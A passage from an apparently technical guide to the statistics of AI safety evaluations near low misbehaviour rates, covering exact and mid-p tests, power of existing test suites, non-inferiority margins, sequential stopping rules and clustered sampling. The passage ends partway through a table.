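Boschloo's test keeps the guarantee. It computes Fisher's p-value for the observed counts, then calculates how often two models with equal rates would produce a p-value that low or lower. This calculation lets the total number of events vary and uses the shared rate that makes such a result most likely. The resulting p-value is never higher than Fisher's, so Boschloo's test detects every difference that Fisher's test does, and some others.

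A better test can raise power without adding participants. In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) developed a method for clinical trials that searches for the exact test with the highest average power. With 150 participants per group and true rates of 1% and 7%, Fisher's test has 70% power at a one-sided threshold of 2.5%, and theirs has 80%. With 50 per group and rates of 1% and 15%, Fisher's test has 64% power and theirs has 81%. Their test takes too long to compute for studies with much more than 300 participants in total. For larger studies they recommend the mid-p test, provided the researchers can accept slightly more false alarms than the threshold allows. Fay and Hunsberger give similar advice. Most safety tests are larger than this, so mid-p is a reasonable default for them.

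One set of counts can therefore have several p-values. Choi and colleagues compare 1 success in 10 trials with 5 in 10, and six standard calculations give p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. An analyst who chooses the test after seeing the counts can often determine the conclusion by that choice, so the analysis plan should specify the test in advance.

Two-sided Fisher tests come in two versions, which disagree when the models have unequal numbers of trials. One doubles the smaller one-sided probability. The other, the usual default in statistics programs, adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one. Fay and Hunsberger apply the default to 7 events in 262 trials against 30 in 494. The p-value is 0.04996, just significant, but the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.177 to 1.014, which includes 1 (no difference). Giving both models the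 same number of trials makes the two versions agree.

A conservative test can be the less cautious choice. Fisher's test makes it harder to show that a new model is safer than the old one, but its low power also makes it more likely to miss an increase in misbehaviour, which helps a developer who wants to report that the new model is no worse.

### When both models get the same prompts

Testers usually give both models the same prompts, so each prompt yields a matched pair of results. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, ignores every prompt on which both models misbehaved or neither did. It uses only the *discordant* pairs, in which exactly one model misbehaved, and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if a fair coin flip decided each pair.

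Pairing can save trials when both models fail on the same few difficult prompts, because it removes variation that the two share, but two models with seven events between them still have at most seven discordant pairs. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests of language models, nine discordant pairs give 80% power only if the true split is at least 91 to 9, and detecting a split of three to one takes about 30. If one model misbehaves half as often as the other and they never fail on the same prompt, the true split is two to one, and detecting it takes about 70 discordant pairs. An unpaired comparison needs the same total, with 47 events from one model and 23 from the other.

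The exact form of McNemar's test is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* illustrates this with a medical study in which a condition was present in 2 of 21 cases on one side of the comparison and 8 of 21 on the other. The exact test gives p = 0.070, and the mid-p version gives p = 0.039. The article advises against reporting the exact conditional test.

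### How often the ranking comes out wrong

Readers of a results table who ignore p-values and assume the model with the lower measured rate is safer will sometimes be wrong. Suppose two models have true misbehaviour rates of 1% and 0.5% and each gets 300 trials, so they average 3 and 1.5 events. Under the binomial distribution, the worse model has the lower count 16.5% of the time and ties with the better one 15.5% of the time. In about a third of such tests, a model that misbehaves twice as often therefore appears equally safe or safer.

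The probability of a reversal or tie falls as the number of trials grows, to about 23% with 500 trials per model and about 4% with 2,000. Even with 2,000 trials per model, a test would find a significant difference less than half the time, so ranking two models correctly is a good deal easier than proving that the ranking is correct. Someone who has to choose one of the models, and has no other reason to prefer either, is better off choosing the one with the lower count.

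Ranking more models, or ranking them on more kinds of attack, creates far more opportunities for two models to swap places. Swaps from one attack to another can arise by chance, so they don't by themselves show that different models are safer against different attacks. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared the number of swaps in real test results with the number expected if no such pattern existed, and found fewer swaps in the real results than chance alone produced.

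Models with very different misbehaviour rates keep their order much more reliably. When Zhang scored one fixed set of responses with 12 versions of the judge's instructions, the least safe and the safest of the six models kept their ranks almost every time, and most reversals were among the four models in between. The experiment varied only the judge's instructions and used one response per request, so new responses could have changed the ranking further.

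Luck also tends to play a part in which model tops a table. Bhatti and Vaddina measured this with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They chose the model with the lowest harm rate on four fifths of the requests and checked it on the remaining fifth. Its harm rate there was about 3 percentage points higher than that of the best model on that fifth. When the held-out requests came from categories of harm absent from the rest, the gap was 11 points, because the model chosen in advance averaged 11% and the best model on each held-out part had no recorded harm. With only two models to choose from and held-out requests similar to the rest, the gap was 0.3 points.

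### Unstable ratios and exaggerated differences

Reports often express an improvement as a percentage. A's 2 events compared with B's 5 would be reported as "60% fewer harmful responses". With one more event from A, the figure would be 40%, and with one fewer it would be 80%, so a single response, or a single decision by the judge, can change the reported reduction by 20 percentage points in either direction.

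B produced five of the seven events, or 71%. The exact 95% confidence interval for B's true share of events is 29% to 96%. With equal numbers of trials, a share s corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s) between the two rates, so the interval for B's residual rate runs from 0.4 to 26 times A's. The data are compatible with B being more than twice as safe as A or far less safe.

If one model has no events, the ratio of the other model's count to its count is undefined. Analysts sometimes avoid this by adding half an event to each count, which turns 5 against 0 into a ratio of 11. Adding a whole event gives 6. Neither ratio is very informative about the models, so it is better to report the two counts.

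Requiring significance doesn't protect against this instability, and in small tests it makes it worse. With the same two models, at rates of 1% and 0.5% and with 300 trials each, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only about 2% of the time. The smallest significant gap is six events (0 against 6), or 2 percentage points. The true difference is half a point, so every significant result overstates it at least fourfold. In about four fifths of the significant results, the better model has no events, so it would appear not to misbehave at all.

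The exaggeration comes from selection. Chance produces both overestimates and underestimates, but in a test with low power only large overestimates pass the threshold, and those are the results people report. In a test with high power, most results pass, including the ones near the truth, so the bias is small. A large safety improvement measured in a few hundred trials will therefore probably shrink in a larger repeat of the test, even if the improvement is real.

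### How much existing test suites can detect

Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of tests, drawing the event counts from the binomial model, and counted how often a one-sided test at the 5% level detected the improvement. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400). None of the eight reached 80%, which would take 3,679 prompts per model with this one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one.

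Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all of them. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit therefore shows what 250 or 2,100 independent trials can detect at rates plausible for a well-trained model, but not that SafetyBench is the better safety test. Kaur justifies putting the suites on one scale by noting that people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

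If anything, these figures overstate the suites' power. Kaur used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and so needs less evidence than a test that allows for either model being worse. The test was also approximate and less strict than Fisher's. With a two-sided Fisher test, 520 trials per model give about 7% power, not 22.6%. Power also depends heavily on the assumed starting rate. At 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites have adequate power, so suites that could compare models well when misbehaviour was common can no longer do so once training has made it rare.

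### What a non-significant difference means

Most comparisons near the floor have too little power for a non-significant result to mean that the models are equally safe. In the running example, such a result is compatible with B misbehaving 26 times as often as A.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether computer-using agents disclose private information. They compared agents that saw both the screen and a text description of it with agents that saw only the text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the disclosure rates were 80.0% and 78.4%, respectively. With 12 to 22 usable runs in each condition, they conclude that the experiment found no detectable difference but did not establish equivalence. Those rates are far from the floor. Near the floor, even more caution is needed because there are fewer events. Claiming equivalence requires a different test, in which researchers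 set the largest acceptable difference in advance (a *non-inferiority margin*, if only a worse result matters) and then rule out anything larger.

A non-significant result can still carry some information. Choi and colleagues recommend likelihood ratios over p-values for comparisons like this, because they depend less on the whole-number jumps in the counts. If B's true rate were twice A's, each event would have a two-thirds chance of coming from B. Five events from B and two from A would then be 1.9 times as probable as if the rates were equal, and 8 times as probable as if A's rate were twice B's. This is weak evidence against equal rates and moderate evidence that B's rate is higher rather than lower. It justifies preferring A if the models are otherwise alike, but not claiming publicly that A is safer.

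### Why bounding one model can still succeed

Although the same 500 trials don't separate A from B, they do limit how high each model's rate could plausibly be. The one-sided upper bounds are 1.25% for A and 2.1% for B, so both models would meet a requirement that the residual rate be below 2.5%. Kaur makes the same point about the eight suites. None has enough prompts to reliably detect a halving from 1%, but seven have more than the 299 needed to show that a model's rate is below 1% if no events occur.

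If a model produces no events in 299 trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below 1%, the tester needs about 2,000 trials and has to allow for some events. A one-sided comparison of a 0.5% model with a 1% model, at the same confidence and with the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 3,679 trials of each, or about 7,400 in all. The comparison needs more trials, though less than four times as many, because the second model's rate has to be estimated, whereas the 1% limit is fixed.

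The advantage of testing against a fixed limit over comparing two models grows much larger as models improve. If a model has a residual rate of 0.1% and the limit stays at 1%, a test of 473 trials that allows at most one event has a 92% chance of showing that the model is below the limit. Distinguishing that model from one with half its rate takes 47,000 trials of each. Better training moves the true rate further below a fixed limit, which makes the limit easier to meet, but the differences between good models shrink along with their rates. A developer can therefore have strong evidence that two models both meet a 1% limit but almost none about which one misbehaves less.

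## Planning a test: limits, stopping rules and many behaviours at once

Testers have to choose the rule for passing a model before they see any results. The simplest rule for a 1% limit, no events in 299 trials, often fails models whose true rate is below the limit. It usually fails a model with a rate of 0.5%, and it fails one with a rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time.

### Choosing a pass rule

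A test can wrongly pass a model above the limit or wrongly fail one below it. Allowing one event without adding trials makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. With one event allowed in 299 trials, a model at exactly 1% would pass 20% of the time, compared with 5% when no events are allowed. The larger tests in the table keep that chance at 5%, while passing models below the limit more often and models above it less often.

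| Trials | Events allowed | Passes at 1.5% | Passes at 1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1.1% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.6% | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 0.4% | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 1,941 | 12 | under 0.1% | 5% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A tester planning a test needs a limit, a hoped-for rate for the model, and a budget of trials. For each number of allowed events, the tester finds the smallest number of trials at which a model at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, then calculates how often a model at the hoped-for rate would pass. With a limit of 1%, an 80% chance of passing requires 473 trials if the hoped-for rate is 0.1%, and 1,941 if it is 0.5%. A model with a rate of 0.5% would therefore probably fail a test limited to 600 trials. The tester can work this out before running any trials, and either raise the budget or accept a looser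 limit. With a limit of 2%, the same model would pass a test of 386 trials with three events allowed 87% of the time.

A model that fails the test may still be within the limit. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a protocol for checking a small model's output before release, therefore uses exact upper and lower bounds to allow three outcomes. With 299 trials and a 1% limit, a model passes under such a rule if it has no events and is judged above the limit if it has seven or more, while one to six events leave the result undecided. A rule can also combine a limit on harm with a minimum level of usefulness. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) approved a safeguard for a computer-using agent only if 95% bounds put harm at 25% or less and task success at 37% or more.

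The limit also has to match how people will use the model. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an agent from each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts is at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit covers only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

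### Showing that a new model is not much worse

A developer replacing a model may need to show only that the new one is not much worse. It can use the non-inferiority test from medicine, which requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in misbehaviour to lie below a chosen margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision models using a margin of 2 percentage points, notes that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

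*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, accepts a margin as part of a claim only if someone could have written it down before the evaluation. Otherwise a developer could see performance drop by 0.8 points and then declare that a one-point drop was acceptable.

A margin can be absolute, such as one percentage point, or relative, such as a doubling. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* allows either kind for yes-or-no outcomes. When rates are near zero, the two kinds lead to very different tests. In the running example, suppose A is the current model and B is its proposed replacement. B's observed rate is 0.6 points higher, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.95 points, so B passes with a margin of 2 points. But the same data are compatible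 with B misbehaving 26 times as often as A, so B would fail with any sensible relative margin.

As misbehaviour becomes rarer, a test needs fewer trials to rule out a given absolute increase in its rate, but more trials to rule out a doubling. If two models have the same true rate, p, an 80% chance of ruling out an absolute increase of d requires about 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d² trials of each model. The same chance of ruling out a doubling requires about 33 instances of misbehaviour from each model, which takes about 33/p trials.

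| True rate of both models | Trials per model to rule out a rise of 1 point | Trials per model to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,460 | 620 |
| 1% | 1,550 | 3,230 |
| 0.1% | roughly 500 | 32,600 |

The formula for an absolute margin fails at 0.1%, where the expected number of events is below one, so the figure for that rate comes from exact bounds. At 1%, a rise of one percentage point is a doubling, but the relative test still needs more trials than the absolute test because its data must also rule out pairs of rates such as 0.7% and 1.4%, which breach the relative margin but not the absolute one.

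An absolute margin can become far too generous when events are rarer than planners expected. A one-point margin allows a rise from 5% to 6%, an increase of a fifth. If the old model's rate turns out to be 0.1%, the same margin allows an elevenfold rise, to 1.1%. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives the general formula for converting an absolute margin into an odds ratio. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, advise planning for a control rate that differs from the expected one. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from observed event rates, which changed the outcome of one trial in four. It suggests using both absolute and relative margins. For a language model, the absolute margin limits the extra harm per million requests, and the relative margin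 prevents a large proportional loss of safety from going unnoticed.

A rule that releases a new model unless the test finds a significant worsening is much easier to satisfy than a non-inferiority rule, which requires evidence that any worsening is within a set margin. A smaller test widens this gap, because it makes the first rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules on an update that was slightly worse than the margin allowed on one slice of the test (a language, for example) and better on all the others. With 32 slices of 512 examples each, the "no detected harm" rule released the update in 99.7% of simulations, and an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

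Margins also add up across releases. A developer that lets the misbehaviour rate rise by up to half a percentage point at each of ten releases could see it rise by five points without failing a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or limiting the total increase across all releases.

### Checking the results before the test is over

All the rules so far assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance, but testers often look at results as they arrive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on experiments that probe models' internal workings, gives the example of checking after 100, 500 and 1,000 runs and points out that ordinary confidence intervals do not account for repeated checks.

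Suppose a tester recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every trial and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. A model with a rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing at trial 299. If it has produced an event by then, testing continues and it can still pass at later trials. The first of these chances come at trials 473, 628 and 773, and they raise the total probability of a pass to 7.6%, 9.3% and 10.7%. With no limit on the number of trials, every such model would eventually pass. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the same point about tests that require no events, noting that if the rule may also pass a model after an event, the combined rule needs its own error calculation.

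One safe alternative is to continue until a set number of events has occurred. If the tenth event comes at trial N, the simple estimate of the rate is 10/N, and the 95% interval runs from about 4.8/N to 17.1/N. That is about half the estimate to 1.7 times it, however rare the behaviour is. Because the test always ends on an event, 10/N is about 11% too high on average, and (10 − 1)/(N − 1) corrects for this. Rarer behaviours need more trials, so ten events take about 1,000 trials at a rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.1%. The test would never end for a model that never misbehaves, so the plan needs a maximum number of trials and a rule for what to conclude on reaching it.

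A *sequential test* lets the tester check after every trial. For a limit of 1%, the tester can keep a score that starts at 1. Each trial without an event multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each event multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or one half. These are the likelihood ratios for a rate of 0.5% against a rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

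so the score has no tendency to grow. It resembles the money of a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. If the true rate is above 1%, the odds are worse still. The tester can therefore stop whenever the score reaches 20 and report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

If no events occur, the score reaches 20 after 595 trials, and each event adds about 138 trials. Reaching 20 takes about 690 trials on average for a model with a rate of 0.1%, and about 1,940 for one with a rate of 0.5%. The fixed test uses 1,941 trials for either model.

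The tester can make bolder bets by using a rate lower than 0.5% in the score. With 0.1%, a clean test ends after 332 trials, but each event adds about 255 more. The boldest version uses a rate of zero and is the same as the simple pass rule: a clean test ends after 299 trials, and a single event reduces the score to zero.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, adds a lower threshold at which the tester gives up. Zhao and colleagues use a lower bound on the average number of trials that any valid test needs. For a model with a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a limit of 1% and an 80% chance of passing, the bound is about 1,230 trials. Wald's test approaches this bound as the permitted error rates become very small.

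Another option is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate at once. The choice of formula matters a great deal near zero. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sequence in which the interval after n trials extends on either side of the observed rate by

√( ln(2 · log₂(2n)/0.05) / (2n) )

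at 95% confidence. With no events at all, the upper end would fall below 1% only after about 32,300 trials. A simpler formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which divides the 5% error among all possible stopping points, would take about 139,000. Both formulas are valid, but their widths depend only on the number of trials, and they take no advantage of the small chance variation in counts of rare events. The gambling score does, so it needs only 595.

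Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to stop asking benchmark questions once the estimate is accurate enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a gambling score to decide when to stop testing an agent. It bounds the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. This probability starts high and falls as the tester discovers more kinds of failure, so a score that began with the first session would lose nearly all its value early on. The method therefore averages many scores that start at different times.

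They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which another model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. With sessions drawn at random, the method needed 3,045 on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The true chance started at about 15% and fell slowly, which left little room between it and the 10% limit. The bound stayed above the true value from start to finish in 97.3% of simulated repeats, against a guaranteed 95%. The result doesn't limit the rate of any particular misbehaviour, and the method counts trivial and disastrous new failures equally.

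### Testing many behaviours

A safety test usually covers many behaviours. If testers compare two models on 20 of them, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, when the tests are independent. The chance is somewhat lower when the behaviours are rare. With 500 trials per model and rates of 1%, Fisher's test gives a false alarm only about 2% of the time for each behaviour, so the chance of at least one across 20 behaviours is about 33%.

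The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 comparisons each p-value must be 0.25% or lower. If one model has 0 events, the other then needs 10 rather than 6 for the difference to count. A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported differences that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 20 p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.25%. It reports that difference and all those before it.

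A developer that will report any improvement it finds among 20 behaviours needs to correct for multiple tests, because each test adds another chance of a false finding. No correction is necessary if it will release a model only when all 20 behaviours pass, because a model that breaches one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that behaviour. However, this rule can reject good models. Suppose all 20 rates are 0.1% and the limits are 1%. With 299 trials per behaviour and no events allowed, the model passes everything about once in 400 attempts. It passes 18% of the time with 473 trials and one event allowed, 59% with 628 trials and two events, and 85% with 773 trials and three events.

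Testing many models creates the same problem as testing many behaviours. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, and released any that passed an uncorrected 5% test. At least one passed in 97.5% of simulations, compared with 3.0% when they divided the 5% by the number of candidates. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) has the same problem because it chooses among 101 thresholds for letting a reasoning model stop early. It applies the same binomial calculation as a pass rule to each threshold, and arranges the tests so the chance of approving one or more unsafe thresholds stays below a chosen level.

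Testers can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by naming one primary measure in advance, such as the total number of events across all behaviours. Using a total also gives the test much more power when the rates fall together. If 20 behaviours each have a rate of 0.1%, detecting a halving in one of them takes about 47,000 trials of that behaviour per model. If all 20 rates halve, detecting the drop in the total takes about 2,350 trials per behaviour per model. But a total can hide a serious failure. Suppose 19 of the rates halve and the other rises tenfold, to 1%. The sum of the 20 rates still falls from 2% to 1.95%, so the new model appears marginally safer.

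A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. It treats the 20 rates as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and uses it as the prior for each behaviour. If the estimated distribution carries as much information as one event in 500 trials, a behaviour with no events in its own 500 trials has an estimated rate of 0.1%, and one with five events has an estimated rate of 0.6% instead of 1%. The estimates are less noisy, but the model tends to underestimate the rate of a behaviour that is much more common than the rest. This bias shrinks with more data, so 50 events in 5,000 trials would give an estimate of 0.93%.

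Neither kind of pooling is suitable for a behaviour that would be unacceptable on its own. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) analyses release rules that require a model to pass a certain number of tests out of a larger set. It excludes mandatory requirements from these rules and gives each its own check. A reasonable plan is to judge overall improvement with one pooled measure, set separate limits for the most serious behaviours, and correct any other differences the developer wants to report.

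### Pooling repeated runs of the baseline

Testers can also gain statistical power by pooling repeated runs of the model they started from. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this helps. It uses 128 trials of each problem to test whether training enabled a small model, Qwen3-8B, to solve competition mathematics problems that it had never solved before. The same arithmetic applies to a misbehaviour that training might have raised from zero.

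Each training experiment began by testing the same untrained model, so eleven independent baseline runs already existed. For a problem with no successes in the baseline, the number of successes needed after training depends on how many of those runs are pooled.

| Baseline runs pooled | Baseline trials | Successes needed in 128 | Chance of detection at a true rate of 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
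| 1 | 128 | 7 | 1% | 46% |
| 3 | 384 | 4 | 25% | 89% |
| 5 | 640 | 3 | 47% | 96% |
| 11 | 1,408 | 2 | 73% | 99% |

These thresholds follow from simple probability. After correction for testing many problems, a detection needed a p-value of just under 1%. With one baseline run and no real change, each success is equally likely to fall before or after training. The chance that all of them fall after training is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%, for seven successes and 1.6% for six, so seven are needed. With eleven baseline runs, only one trial in twelve comes from the trained model, so two successes are enough because the chance that both come from that model is (1/12)², or 0.7%.

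Pooling is valid only if the baseline runs are alike. Xu and colleagues found that counts varied between runs about as much as the binomial model predicts. They also compared each baseline run with the pool, as if it came from a trained model, and found no difference in any of the 660 tests.

Repeated baseline runs can also show that a rule gives false alarms. One candidate rule counted a problem as newly solved if it went from no successes to at least two. In a single comparison of the untrained model with itself, the rule gave no false alarms on 25 problems. Over all 110 ordered pairs of baseline runs, its false-alarm rate was 5.8%. Four runs were too few to measure that rate well, since different sets of four gave estimates from 2.2% to 9.8%.

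The team also ran a refusal test three times on the same stored models. The measured change in the refusal rate after one kind of training was −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the second result was significant, and anyone who had done only that run would have reported a loss of safety.

Running more trials of the old model reduces only the uncertainty about that model's rate. If testers knew the rate was exactly 1%, they would still need about 2,500 trials of the new model to detect a halving, compared with 4,670 trials of each model when they have to measure both rates.

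## Repeated sampling and prompts that resemble one another

The usual bounds and comparisons require independent trials, but testers often write a limited number of prompts and sample each one several times. Suppose they write 50 prompts and collect 20 responses to each. The 1,000 responses would be as informative as 1,000 independent trials if every prompt had the same chance of a bad response, but only as informative as 50 if all 20 responses to a prompt always came out the same way. Most tests fall somewhere between, depending on how much the chance of a bad response varies from prompt to prompt.

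### What more samples per prompt can reduce

A measured rate varies by chance for two reasons: the testers might have chosen other prompts, and the model might have given other responses to the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With the same number of responses to every prompt,

variance of the measured rate = (variance between prompts)/(number of prompts) + (variance within prompts)/(number of responses)

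Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Adding prompts reduces both, while adding responses per prompt reduces only prediction noise.

Suppose one prompt in ten produces the misbehaviour 10% of the time and the others never do. The average rate is 1%, the variance between prompts is 0.0009, and the variance within them is 0.009. With 50 prompts and 20 responses to each, the variance between prompts adds 0.000018 (0.0009/50) to the variance of the estimated rate, and the variance within them adds 0.000009 (0.009/1,000). The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 0.52 percentage points. With one response to each of 1,000 different prompts, the standard error would be 0.31 points.

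Going from one response per prompt to 20 removes 86% of the variance in this example. But even unlimited responses to the same 50 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.42 points. The testers could get the same precision from 1,000 responses by using 100 prompts and sampling each ten times.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation within prompts, because the model always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In a true/false test whose questions have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the average. On a safety test, similar rounding can turn a small probability of harm into zero, so the test no longer measures the rate users would experience at the model's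 normal temperature.

### The design effect

The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. A cluster can be the set of responses to one prompt, or a family of prompts built from one template. If each cluster contains m trials, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Kish. Treating repeated measurements as independent is a familiar mistake in other sciences, where it is called pseudoreplication.

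Kaur gives an example with ten trials per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 500 trials give as much information as about 263 independent ones. With 25 trials per cluster, the design effect rises to 3.4, and 500 trials are equivalent to about 147 independent ones.

The table gives the effective sample size for a test with 50 prompts.

| Responses per prompt | Total responses | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
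|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 240 | 179 | 83 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 840 | 345 | 95 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,513 | 459 | 99 |
| Unlimited | – | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |

When the average rate is 1%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the standard deviation of rates across prompts is about three times the average. That much variation is plausible for safety-trained models, because a few prompts often account for most of the events.

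Different prompts can form a cluster too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests, first treating the questions as independent and then allowing for correlation within groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the groups roughly tripled the standard error. By the design effect, those questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates 250 school mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.9, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. None of these tests measures misbehaviour, so the correlations may not carry over, but they show how much ρ can vary between tests.

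Responses to different wordings of a request are usually less alike than repeated responses to one wording. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, one question was about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about five in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst of the 25 versions. Sampling the original wording any feasible number of times would not have revealed this. With ten trials, it is therefore better to sample one response to each of ten wordings than ten responses to one wording, although ten unrelated requests are better still for estimating an average over requests.

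### Intervals for clustered counts

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size usually isn't one. The event count is also a problem. If model A's 500 trials in the running example are equivalent to 263 independent trials, keeping both events would give a rate of 0.76% instead of the observed 0.4%. Scaling the events down as well would give 1.05 events, which isn't a possible count.

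A *beta-binomial model* describes the clustering directly. It gives each prompt its own event rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and treats the responses to that prompt as independent trials at that rate. The probability of d events in m responses to one prompt is then

P(d) = C(m, d) · B(a + d, b + m − d) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The average rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies this formula to the number of correct answers in ten attempts at each question. As a + b grows, the prompts' rates become more alike and the formula approaches the ordinary binomial one.

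Clustering makes a clean result more likely at any given average rate, because the events tend to share prompts. At an average rate of 0.55%, 20 independent responses would all be clean 90% of the time. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, all 20 are clean 94% of the time, and all 1,000 responses to 50 such prompts are clean 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean responses to 50 prompts is therefore 0.55%, whereas the rule of three gives 0.30%.

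| Correlation | Effective sample size | Bound using effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 840 | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.86% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic in the middle rows because the design effect describes how much an estimate varies, and the probability of seeing no events does not change in the same proportion.

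But the beta-binomial bound requires a value for ρ, and a test without events provides almost no information about it. The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. If a few prompts produce events about a tenth of the time and the rest never do, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.69% instead of 0.55%. The last row of the table avoids both assumptions by counting each prompt as one trial, with an event if any of its 20 responses is bad. The average rate per response can't exceed the share of prompts with at least one bad response, so 5.8% is a valid bound whatever the correlation. It is about ten times the bound in the middle row, which is a strong argument for using the next 1,000 trials on new prompts.

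When a test produces some events, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlation within clusters from the data. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum. With fewer, the standard errors tend to be too small. In simulations of small tests by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely. They propose a Bayesian model instead, which draws each cluster's rate from a beta distribution and puts a prior on how widely those rates vary. When the rate is close to zero, that prior matters as much as the prior on the rate.

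### One answer or 10,000

A published percentage can count either prompts or responses. The 1.6% and 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B are shares of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not shares of all responses. The table gives this share for all five models, first with one *greedy* answer (the most probable token every time) and then with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

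| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
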